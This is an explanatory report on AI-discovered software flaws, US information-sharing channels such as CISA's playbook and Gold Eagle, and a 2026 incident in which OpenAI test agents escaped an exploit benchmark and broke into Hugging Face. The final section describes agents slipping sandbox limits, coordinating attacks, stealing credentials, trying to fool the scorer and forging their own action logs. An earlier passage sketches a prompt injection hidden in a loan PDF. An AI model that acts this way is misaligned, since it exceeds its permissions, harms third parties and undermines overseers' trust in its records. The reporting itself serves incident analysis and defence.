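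Anthropic's argument for secrecy is convincing for the details of an unfixed flaw. But it doesn't explain why the public can't know how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have fixes, since that total wouldn't help anyone break into a computer.

VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws it traced to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also be expected to use few of the flaws if defenders found and fixed them first, so the low number doesn't prove that the danger was exaggerated.

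### Do other models find the same flaws?

Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported in February that Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries. The UK AI Security Institute later judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on its cyber tests.

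Curl provides the closest thing to an independent replication. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl in the spring, and the maintainers confirmed one. After Stenberg published that result in May, other researchers sent in so many reports that the next release fixed a record 18 flaws. AISLE, a security company that sells its own AI tool for finding flaws, found six of the 18. By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, while the two Anthropic scans had produced six.

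The comparison was unfair because many teams with different tools had months to search, while Mythos Preview scanned the program once. But it shows that Mythos missed flaws that other people and tools could find, in one of the most carefully examined programs in the world. Garrity lists further cases in which someone else found the flaw first, including 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

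Evidence also suggests that Mythos was better. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with it in Firefox 150 as with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148, though Mozilla was also improving the software around the model. The gap is clearer in turning flaws into working attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4% of such tasks on one benchmark, while the models then on sale succeeded in almost none. Schneier therefore seems largely right that defenders didn't need Mythos to start finding flaws, but wrong if he meant that it offered attackers nothing new.

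### Early access and wider release

Microsoft, Apple and Google could search their products with Mythos months before most of their competitors could. Customers gained too, because a fix in Firefox or Windows reaches many users. But a small company whose code no partner used got no such help. Even Stenberg, who was supposed to receive access through Glasswing, never ran the model himself. According to Heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, a third party did the scan for him after problems with the setup.

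Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raises a different concern, that restricted access concentrates power and risk. It quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who observed that one private company now held powerful attacks on almost every well-known software project. This also makes the model's weights more tempting to steal. Releasing the model to everyone would have avoided this concentration, but it would have given attackers the same abilities immediately.

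Other companies sell early protection more explicitly. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that IBM and Red Hat have fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries through a programme called Lightwell. Paying customers get fixes adapted to the old versions they use, while everyone else waits for the public release. The companies haven't named the libraries or given severity ratings, so outsiders can check even less than with Glasswing.

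Anthropic widened access in steps. The safeguards on Fable 5, the public model released in June, blocked much security work, but on August 21 Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5, the preview's successor. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model their own instructions, such as to write an attack. A list of unfixed flaws could also help an attacker, so the safety of this arrangement depends partly on who the customers are. On October 6 Anthropic opened a programme with three levels of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of those levels.

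The original partners therefore had about four and a half months before other businesses could scan for flaws with a model of this kind. Mozilla used the time well, but open-source projects made much less progress. In early September, shortly after the August release, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes for 26,153 candidate flaws.

Wider access lets more people look for the remaining flaws, including those in Anthropic's queue. Stenberg expects that somebody else would have found and reported the 45 problems in curl if his team hadn't asked Anthropic to look. Curl now publishes most such reports immediately so that volunteers can help with them. That is reasonable for minor bugs, but a serious flaw still needs secrecy and a quick fix. In October the project brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one significant flaw, and fixed 21 lesser ones in the same release. Stenberg says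 curl may leave OSS Scanner if the findings remain so trivial.

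## US government channels: from the 2025 incident playbook to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government has two voluntary channels for learning about AI security problems before the public does. The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA published in January 2025, explains how companies can report attacks on AI systems. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House launched in July 2026, collects reports of the many software flaws that AI models now find. Neither channel has published any results. CISA had lost about a third of its staff by the time Gold Eagle opened.

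### Reporting an attack on an AI system

CISA wrote the playbook with its partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings together companies, US agencies and foreign governments. To prepare, they held two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through their response to a simulated attack. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to know what companies do when an attack on an AI system unfolds in several stages, what they would be willing to share, and where their plans and the government's fell short. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (power, water, banking and the like) tried out a draft of the playbook.

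In announcing the final version, CISA addressed it to organisations that adopt AI as well as those that build it. That is sensible, because the customer is often the first to see the damage. Suppose a regional bank runs an assistant that reads loan applications, and an applicant hides instructions in a PDF. The assistant obeys them and sends parts of other customers' files to an outside website. The playbook has a checklist for such reports, and the bank's answers might look like this:

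| What CISA wants to know | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| What happened | The loan assistant sent parts of 212 customers' files to an unknown website |
| How the bank noticed | An engineer saw odd web requests from the assistant's server on November 10 |
| Which AI system | An assistant built on a hosted model, with access to the bank's document store |
| How the attack worked | Prompt injection, in white text on a white page |
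| Technical traces | The hidden text, the website's address and the times of the requests |
| What the bank has done | Cut off the assistant's web access and told the model's developer |
| Who may see the report | TLP:AMBER |

CISA would check the report, ask about anything unclear, and compare it with what other companies and agencies have seen. It could then share the report without identifying the bank. Other banks could block the website and search their own records for it, and the model's developer could train the next version on the hidden text. Because the bank chose the AMBER label, CISA would need its permission before putting those details in a public advisory.

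The bank gains little from the report, since it has already stopped the leak. Reporting mostly helps its competitors, and the bank takes on some legal risk by doing it.

### What the 2015 act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk. It is often called CISA 2015 and is separate from the agency with the same initials, which Congress created in 2018. The act covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious address or a description of a flaw, and "defensive measures", such as a filter that blocks an attack. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists the act's protections from lawsuits, antitrust claims and regulatory enforcement. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* adds that the public can't obtain the shared reports through freedom of information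 requests, and that a company doesn't lose legal privilege over a document by sharing it.

Nobody could sue the bank for giving CISA the website's address and the hidden text. The bank would first have to remove any customer details that aren't needed to understand the attack. But the 212 customers could still sue over the loss of their data, because the act protects sharing information about a break-in, not the security failure behind it. The report also wouldn't count as any notice the bank owes its customers or its regulator.

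The act fits some AI problems better than others. A prompt injection that steals data is plainly a cyber threat indicator. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent is less clearly one, because the act defines security controls as measures that protect computer systems and the information in them, and this jailbreak harms neither. An AI company that shared such a jailbreak with a rival might therefore have to rely on the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement instead of the act.

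### Has anyone used the playbook?

There is no public evidence that anyone has sent CISA a report under the 2025 playbook. CISA has not published a count of reports, or an example of one that helped another organisation. Companies may have sent some in confidence, and the exercises may have been useful simply because engineers and officials met and learned whom to call.

An older CISA scheme, Automated Indicator Sharing, gives reason for doubt. It passes technical traces, called indicators, directly between government and industry computers, so nobody has to write a report. In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, found that use of the scheme had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. Participants shared 93% fewer indicators in 2022 than in 2020. One large federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns,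 and CISA had no plan for recruiting or keeping contributors.

The 93% figure probably overstates how much interest companies lost, since one agency caused much of the fall. The scheme differs from the playbook, which produces a few detailed reports instead of millions of addresses. But the playbook has the same weakness because it depends on companies continuing to volunteer information and on CISA having the staff to keep them interested.

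### CISA loses people and influence

CISA published the playbook six days before President Trump took office. The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, says the agency lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under his administration. Cybersecurity Dive reports that more than a thousand people left, including experts in AI security. The White House later proposed cutting the agency's budget by a further $700 million. Nick Andersen, the acting director, said the agency was ready for the work the president's June 2026 order gave it.

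People who deal with CISA were less confident. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) cites an industry source who said that companies found it harder to know with whom to share threat intelligence, and that the remaining staff seemed to have less authority to work with them. Two other sources said CISA had played a secondary role in the response to Mythos. These are anonymous opinions, but a checklist is less useful to a company that doesn't know who will read it.

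The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a new channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security, according to SC Media's *Trump’s AI Action Plan pairs security push with regulatory rollback*. Banks, power companies and other industries have long had such centers, through which members warn one another about attacks. One for AI could have reached the start-ups and business customers that the Frontier Model Forum leaves out. In February 2026, however, Andersen reported only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when it would end, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

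In October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. Geller (2026) notes in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that CISA was absent from the public discussion of the group, and experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. The agency may still take part less visibly, because the task force is supposed to consult the Department of Homeland Security.

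The task force could also make the playbook partly obsolete. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about break-ins and attempts to bypass safeguards. The task force has 120 days to report to the president.

### A law that Congress renews a few months at a time

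The 2015 act has survived two lapses. The first began on October 1, 2025, when the government shut down. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) records that Congress revived the act on November 12 until January 30, 2026. After a second short lapse, Congress extended it to September 30. It did not expire then because the House passed another extension on September 1 by 370 votes to 48. MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions* gives the new expiry date as December 11, 2026.

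Most of Congress and the industry want a longer renewal. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and wants to address free speech concerns at the same time, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Supporters have put a renewal through 2035 into the House version of the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that this version would also add a definition of AI to the act and require the government to keep a real-time system for sharing indicators.

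On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a large spending bill that might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that negotiators had not yet released the text. Companies couldn't know whether the protections would end in eight days or last another nine years.

The damage done by the lapses is hard to measure. Denis Calderone of the consultancy Suzu Labs said in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) that some organisations paused their sharing programmes entirely in 2025, but Computer Weekly judged that the effect on actual sharing seemed limited. Both may be right, since a few companies with cautious legal departments could have stopped sharing while most carried on. Repeated short renewals may do more harm than one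 lapse, because a company that needs three months to negotiate a sharing agreement has little reason to start if the law might expire before it finishes.

### How Gold Eagle is supposed to work

Executive Order 14409, which also set up the voluntary framework for early government access to AI models, directed the Treasury secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) quotes the provision. The Treasury was to work with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA, and with any AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. AI companies would look for flaws, software companies would write fixes, and operators would install them.

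The White House announced the result, Gold Eagle, on July 14. From what officials have disclosed, a report is supposed to pass through these stages:

1. Someone finds a flaw with an AI model and submits it through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, runs this online system, and CISA already used it for ordinary flaw reports.
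2. Software, some of it using AI, checks whether the flaw is real, removes duplicates and ranks what is left.
3. The most important reports go to CERT/CC, which can then coordinate disclosure.
4. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first and help with the repairs.
5. The clearinghouse sends the fixes, or advice on how to manage without one, to federal agencies and infrastructure operators.

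Suppose three companies' AI models independently find the same flaw in a small open-source library used for remote access. Without a clearinghouse, the library's only maintainer would get three long reports and have to work out that they describe the same mistake. Gold Eagle would merge the reports. If it also knew that five manufacturers build the library into water pump controllers, and that a hostile government has been probing water companies, it could give the flaw higher priority and warn all five at once. A town that can't switch off its pumps to install an update could block remote access until the next planned maintenance.

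The last stage is the hardest to do safely, because every utility that receives a warning could leak it. At the launch, a senior official told The Record (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*) that Gold Eagle was already taking in and checking flaws, but its staff were still building a way to distribute the information without leaks.

Accounts of the project have become more modest since then. The White House presented it as a new model for cyber defence. A month later CISA called it a software capability for handling AI-generated reports in bulk, and told people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes the agency describing new tools that support the VINCE platform. On that description, Gold Eagle is mainly a better front end for an existing system,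 which is less impressive but easier to deliver.

Gold Eagle also covers only one of the two jobs called AI security. It handles software flaws that AI has found, in any kind of product. It isn't a place to report poisoned training data or stolen model weights. The AI center proposed in 2025 would have been better suited to those reports. CISA directs companies under active attack to the older incident channels.

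### Who takes part, and what it has produced

The government has published almost nothing about who takes part in Gold Eagle or what it has done. The White House's launch statement (2026) mentions open-source partners and infrastructure companies without naming any. SC Media expected Anthropic to take part (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026), and an official told The Record that Gold Eagle would use models like Mythos to look for flaws. There is no public count of reports received, duplicates removed or flaws fixed.

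Jay Gazlay, who manages CISA's work on software flaws, gave the most recent official account on October 28. He said that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI sorting the incoming reports, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. The word "preparing" suggests that most of that capacity didn't yet exist, three months after the White House announced that intake had begun.

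Mayer Brown points out that outsiders also don't know how Gold Eagle chooses which software to test, how long its members keep a flaw to themselves, or whether a software company that learns of one may warn its own customers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) adds that it isn't clear how a company joins. It also says that bank supervisors may one day expect well-run banks to act on Gold Eagle's warnings, so even a bank that never volunteered to take part could be judged on whether it does.

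The missing embargo rules matter most to maintainers, who need to know who will see a report, and when, before deciding whether to cooperate.

### The case against a federal clearinghouse

Most of the public criticism comes from experts whom Cybersecurity Dive interviewed a month after the launch. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the start-up Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. He said that Congress had already given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws, and that the administration should rehire the agency's staff and rebuild its relationships with industry.

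Participation is voluntary, so Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw or to stop scanning software that someone else has already scanned. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, said researchers around the world would go on scanning what they liked and reporting directly to maintainers. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's scans. Companies may also hesitate to tell the government about a flaw in their own product before they have a fix. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief now at Keeper Security, wants stronger legal protection for companies that do.

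The 2015 act already gives some protection, and a White House official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. This is partly true, because senders would lose that protection and many companies would no longer be willing to send anything. But CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites a separate law that lets the agency receive reports of flaws, so VINCE could stay open if the 2015 act expired. The act's protection against lawsuits generally applies only to reports that reach the government through the Department of Homeland Security. A company should therefore be safer reporting through a CISA system than writing to the Treasury, but Wiley Rein still advises participants to check with their lawyers that the act covers what they do.

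Staffing may be the most immediate problem. Moussouris doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive warns that reports could wait for weeks or months. The wait depends heavily on the sorting software. Suppose, for illustration, that 200,000 reports arrive in a year and the software sets aside 90% of them as duplicates, errors or trivial flaws, leaving 20,000 for people to review. An analyst who handles four a day for 225 days gets through 900 a year, so the work needs about 22 analysts. If the software sets aside only 80%, those 22 analysts face 40,000 reports and fall behind by about 20,000 a year. A report that arrives after six months would then wait about six months for its turn.

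Stricter software would shorten the queue but would risk rejecting more reports of serious flaws. If one in a hundred of the 180,000 rejected reports describes a serious flaw, 1,800 serious flaws are not passed on. Gazlay is relaxed about rejection in general, saying that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored". He wants proof that someone can exploit a flaw before he tells anyone to act. That is a reasonable rule, but a flaw can be more serious than it first appears. His own team used an AI model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only crash a program, into one that let an attacker run commands.

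The experts also objected to putting the Treasury in charge. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which helps explain the choice, but Moussouris said the department had neither the experience nor the relationships. Researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC for decades, and coordination depends on the trust built over that time. The objection matters less at intake, which CERT/CC and CISA still handle, than when somebody has to decide whether a flaw in banking software should take priority over one in hospital software.

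### A store of unpatched flaws

Moussouris also worries that Gold Eagle puts many unpatched flaws in one place. Attackers could look for them all in VINCE instead of having to break into hundreds of projects. The number they would find depends on how fast flaws arrive and how long they stay unfixed. If 50 serious flaws come in each day and each takes 60 days to fix, the store holds 3,000 at any moment. If fixes take 20 days, it holds 1,000. If reports come in faster than makers can fix the flaws, the store keeps growing and becomes a more attractive target. Faster repair is the best protection for the store as well as for users.

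The risk already existed, since Anthropic alone had told maintainers about more than 4,000 flaws that were still unfixed in November. But Gold Eagle would combine lists of unfixed flaws from several companies, and the administration had not said by the launch how it would protect them. Gold Eagle could reduce the risk by storing only enough information to recognise duplicates and leaving the technical details with the finder and the maintainer. That would make flaws harder to check, because an analyst can't confirm one without the details.

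Those with access under the order include the NSA, which also conducts espionage and has a use for unfixed flaws. The 2015 act restricts agencies to using shared information for security and a few other purposes, such as responding to threats to life, which should rule out espionage. A researcher abroad may not find that reassuring, particularly while the act is always a few weeks or months from expiring. It would help if the government published a promise not to exploit flaws it learns about through Gold Eagle, even though outsiders couldn't verify that it kept the promise.

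### What the government can add

The best argument for Gold Eagle is that the government knows things about attackers that maintainers don't. A volunteer with 40 reports can judge how bad each flaw is in theory, but not which ones a foreign intelligence service is looking for this month. Deciding which flaws to fix first also matters more as the number of reports grows. The Google Threat Intelligence Group found that flaw disclosures doubled between January and July 2026, according to IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. CISA already has federal civilian agencies rank their repairs by actual risk of attack, under a directive that followed the June order.

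The government can also reach the people who have to install the fixes. Many towns and small utilities have no security staff and don't know which libraries run inside their equipment. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, told GovCIO Media & Research that these towns and utilities could gain the most from shared information. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, said that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it is "a really important role for the government." Even Moussouris saw value in a well-run clearinghouse that checked reports before they reached maintainers and sent fixes to everyone affected.

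These benefits come mostly from the later stages of the process, but the publicly described parts of Gold Eagle deal mostly with intake. Lorenc thought worries about false reports were already somewhat out of date, because companies had become better at using the models to find real flaws. The curl team's experience partly supports him. Most of its November reports described real problems, but the team lacked people to deal with them. A clearinghouse that provided engineers to maintainers would help more than one that sent them better-sorted lists.

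Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately, because without one, nobody could tell whether Gold Eagle had helped. The most useful measure would be how long water or power companies take to install a fix after Gold Eagle warns them, compared with how long they take to fix similar flaws it didn't handle.

### Lightwell, Akrites and Athena

Private groups have set up similar projects. IBM and Red Hat run Lightwell, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and Chainguard created Athena. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, questioned why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could have put more money into existing ones.

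The sponsors have different incentives. Lightwell's customers pay IBM and Red Hat, which funds engineers and gives the companies a reason to keep repairing old versions that volunteers no longer support. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many of the open-source projects receiving the reports, has less reason to favour anyone, though large technology companies pay much of its budget. Chainguard sells secured versions of open-source software, so it benefits from learning of flaws early. Gold Eagle has no customers to favour, but it answers to an administration that could change its priorities or shut it down.

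| Project | Who runs it | Main advantage | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA, the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon | Intelligence on attackers; contact with infrastructure operators | Few staff, unpublished rules, and an NSA role |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Paid engineers who adapt fixes to old versions | Paying customers get those fixes first |
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation | Close ties to maintainers | Depends on large companies for funds |
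| Athena | Chainguard | A business built on repairing open-source code | Its owner sells protection against the same flaws |

Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hopes the projects will cooperate and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Drawing one up will be difficult, because two clearinghouses can't tell that they hold the same flaw unless they trust each other enough to compare unpublished reports. Comparing reports means more people know about each flaw during the embargo, but without it a maintainer could receive reports of the same flaw from all four projects, with four different deadlines.

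A division of labour would avoid some of this. The private projects could find flaws and help write the fixes, since they have the engineers and are already known to the maintainers. Gold Eagle could handle the few flaws that threaten infrastructure across the country, and warn operators who have never heard of the library involved. Lorenc expects something close to this in practice, because few people who find a bug will think first of a government clearinghouse, but some will turn to it when they know a flaw needs national coordination.

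## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and what disclosure revealed

On July 16, 2026, two days after the White House launched Gold Eagle, Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had used AI agents to break into its systems. On July 20 OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Over the next five weeks the two companies, a software supplier and a team of outside investigators published what they knew. Each account filled gaps in the earlier ones, and several also corrected errors.

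### The first notice

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited flaws in the software the company uses to process datasets. The intruder then stole credentials, such as passwords and keys, and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. By the time of the notice, Hugging Face had shut the intruder out, repaired the flaws and told law enforcement. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords.

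Hugging Face also said what it didn't know. It could tell from the thousands of rapid actions that agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they ran on or who was behind them. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. Waiting for those answers would have made the notice more complete, but users would have kept using tokens that the intruder might have stolen.

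OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected any of its data.

### Two investigations of one attack

On July 19 a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. OpenAI's test agents weren't supposed to have unrestricted internet access, so they used Artifactory to install the software they needed. Engineers found that agents had taken control of it. The next day the engineers found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them.

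Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its own attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Before that exchange, each company had part of the evidence:

| Evidence | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Had logs of much of it | Knew only what Hugging Face had announced |
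| Stolen credentials | Knew the attacker had taken them | Had found copies in its agents' files |
| Account on the outside service | Had seen it during its investigation | Knew its agents had used it |
| OpenAI's Artifactory server | Had seen its address during its investigation | Knew agents had taken it over |

OpenAI (2026) told the public about the break-in on July 21, in a post with a headline about partnering with Hugging Face to address a security incident. OpenAI explained that its agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of exploiting flaws in real software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and on an unreleased model.

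OpenAI would probably have discovered the connection even without the public notice, because the credentials gave it a reason to call Hugging Face. But the two companies could then have settled the matter privately. Once Hugging Face had announced an attack by an unknown party, OpenAI's silence would have left users and the police searching for a culprit that OpenAI could name.

Chance also played a part, because the alert on July 19 concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, one that did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the break-in only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, Hugging Face would have had to trace the attack from the server address in its own records.

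### What OpenAI had missed

Within days, OpenAI was under pressure to release more detail. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, Forlini (2026) quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted the company to share far more so that others could learn from the incident.

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on July 27, and Schneier (2026) reprinted long extracts in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, mostly from logs on an outside computer that the agents used as a base. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected to hacking tests. Fortune (2026) contrasted this 23-page report, to which OpenAI had contributed, with OpenAI's own update of seven bullet points.

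Hugging Face could describe what happened on its systems, but it had to guess at the agents' purpose. OpenAI had their written reasoning and the history of the test. Its staff presented much of this on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference, and OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26. They revealed that the company had missed several warnings:

- In May an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others began leaving notes too, and Artifactory became a message board. By May 26 agents had also found a way through it to the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May.
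- On June 27 a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. They advised that the test could continue.
- On July 4 the agents overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. Engineers found that somebody had created an unauthorised administrator account. They rebuilt the system, and hacking tests resumed on July 7. By the next day agents had reached the internet again by another route.

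The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI had failed to share information internally before the question of telling anyone else arose. It acknowledges that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

OpenAI wrote in its July 21 post that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but the post left out the earlier alerts, which made the account more flattering to OpenAI. The company may not yet have worked out the full history, but readers who stopped following the story in July would have been left with the wrong impression.

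The May activity also involved Hugging Face. Agents found six users' tokens on the internet and used them to create a repository on the site and run a program there that relayed their web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. But if it had investigated in May and told Hugging Face, the site's staff could have cancelled those tokens and searched for others that users had exposed. In July the agents began their attack with 14 exposed tokens.

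### Corrections to the early accounts

| Early account | Later finding |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face's timeline referred to "the agent" | About 700 agents took part |
| OpenAI described the unreleased model as "pre-release" | It was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release |
| The agents wanted to steal the test's answers | They mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored |
| The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials | The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to some systems |

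The correction about the agents' purpose affects how to prevent another attack. Hiding the answers more carefully would have helped little, because the agents had already worked out how to produce them. They expected the scoring program to also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

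Corrections reach fewer people than the first story. The security news site breached.company (2026) admitted that its early coverage had been wrong. But in November, nearly three months after the final reports, Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) still referred to "dozens" of agents.

### Repairs at JFrog and elsewhere

OpenAI reported a flaw in Artifactory to JFrog on July 6 and more flaws later. On July 21, it mentioned a flaw in a package tool without naming the product. JFrog released fixes on July 27, and its release notes listed eight CVEs credited to OpenAI, according to Willison (2026) in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. JFrog did not at first explain under what conditions an attacker could use the flaws, information customers needed to judge their own risk.

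JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that speed of repair now matters most. JFrog points out that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. But the quick patch did not stop the agents, which exploited more unknown flaws in Artifactory on July 9 and July 13. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that test environment and now runs its agents behind several separate barriers.

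The agents also used a recent Linux flaw that was already public. On July 19 they downloaded working attack code for it, adapted the code, and took control of one of OpenAI's machines, where the company had not yet installed the fix. Publishing attack code before users have installed the fix creates this danger, even for a leading AI company.

Other defenders could use the published details. The security company Elastic matched each stage of the attack to alerts that its customers could switch on the same day. Many of these alerts already existed, because the agents had mostly followed the steps of a conventional break-in.

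### Why hosted models refused to help

When Hugging Face began analysing the attack, it sent its logs to leading AI models that run on their developers' servers. The logs contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. The safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

Hugging Face switched to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers. Agents using the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that Hugging Face says would usually take days. GLM-5.2 also helped decipher commands the attackers had encrypted. Neither the logs nor the stolen credentials in them had to leave the company.

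At the time, Hugging Face noted that no usage policy had restrained the attacker, which turned out to be a set of models whose developer had disabled the filters for a test. Willison (2026) called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models was making it harder to secure software. Hugging Face was more cautious, saying it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and it shared its experience with the companies concerned.

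OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets approved security teams use its models for defensive work. OpenAI also encouraged others to apply. Such programmes, like the one Anthropic opened in October, suit organisations that join before they need help, because a hospital that has just discovered a break-in may not have time to apply.

Hugging Face therefore advises defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. This is good advice for a technology company, but a small clinic is unlikely to have the hardware or the staff, so it would depend on a security firm that does.

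The outside investigators OpenAI invited in July ran into the same filters at OpenAI's offices. The company switched the filters off for them, which they called crucial to their work.

### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated how the agents had behaved. They took no payment from OpenAI, although they used about $400,000 in free credits for its models. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI released its technical report.

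Investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but would produce information for the group. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% soon joined it. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search for agents that tried to warn a human found none, though three to six briefly considered it.

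The agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command, or had changed the output. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, apparently meant to fool the scoring program rather than people. But every account of the incident depends on such records, and the investigators say they can't rule out that a more skilful forgery escaped notice.

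The first visit, at the end of July, was supposed to be the only one. Over the first two visits OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which its staff selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators sampled messages about the attack and found that most of the agents that had written them were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back in mid-August and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. In the final sample of 100 messages, the investigators linked all but one to an agent in their data.

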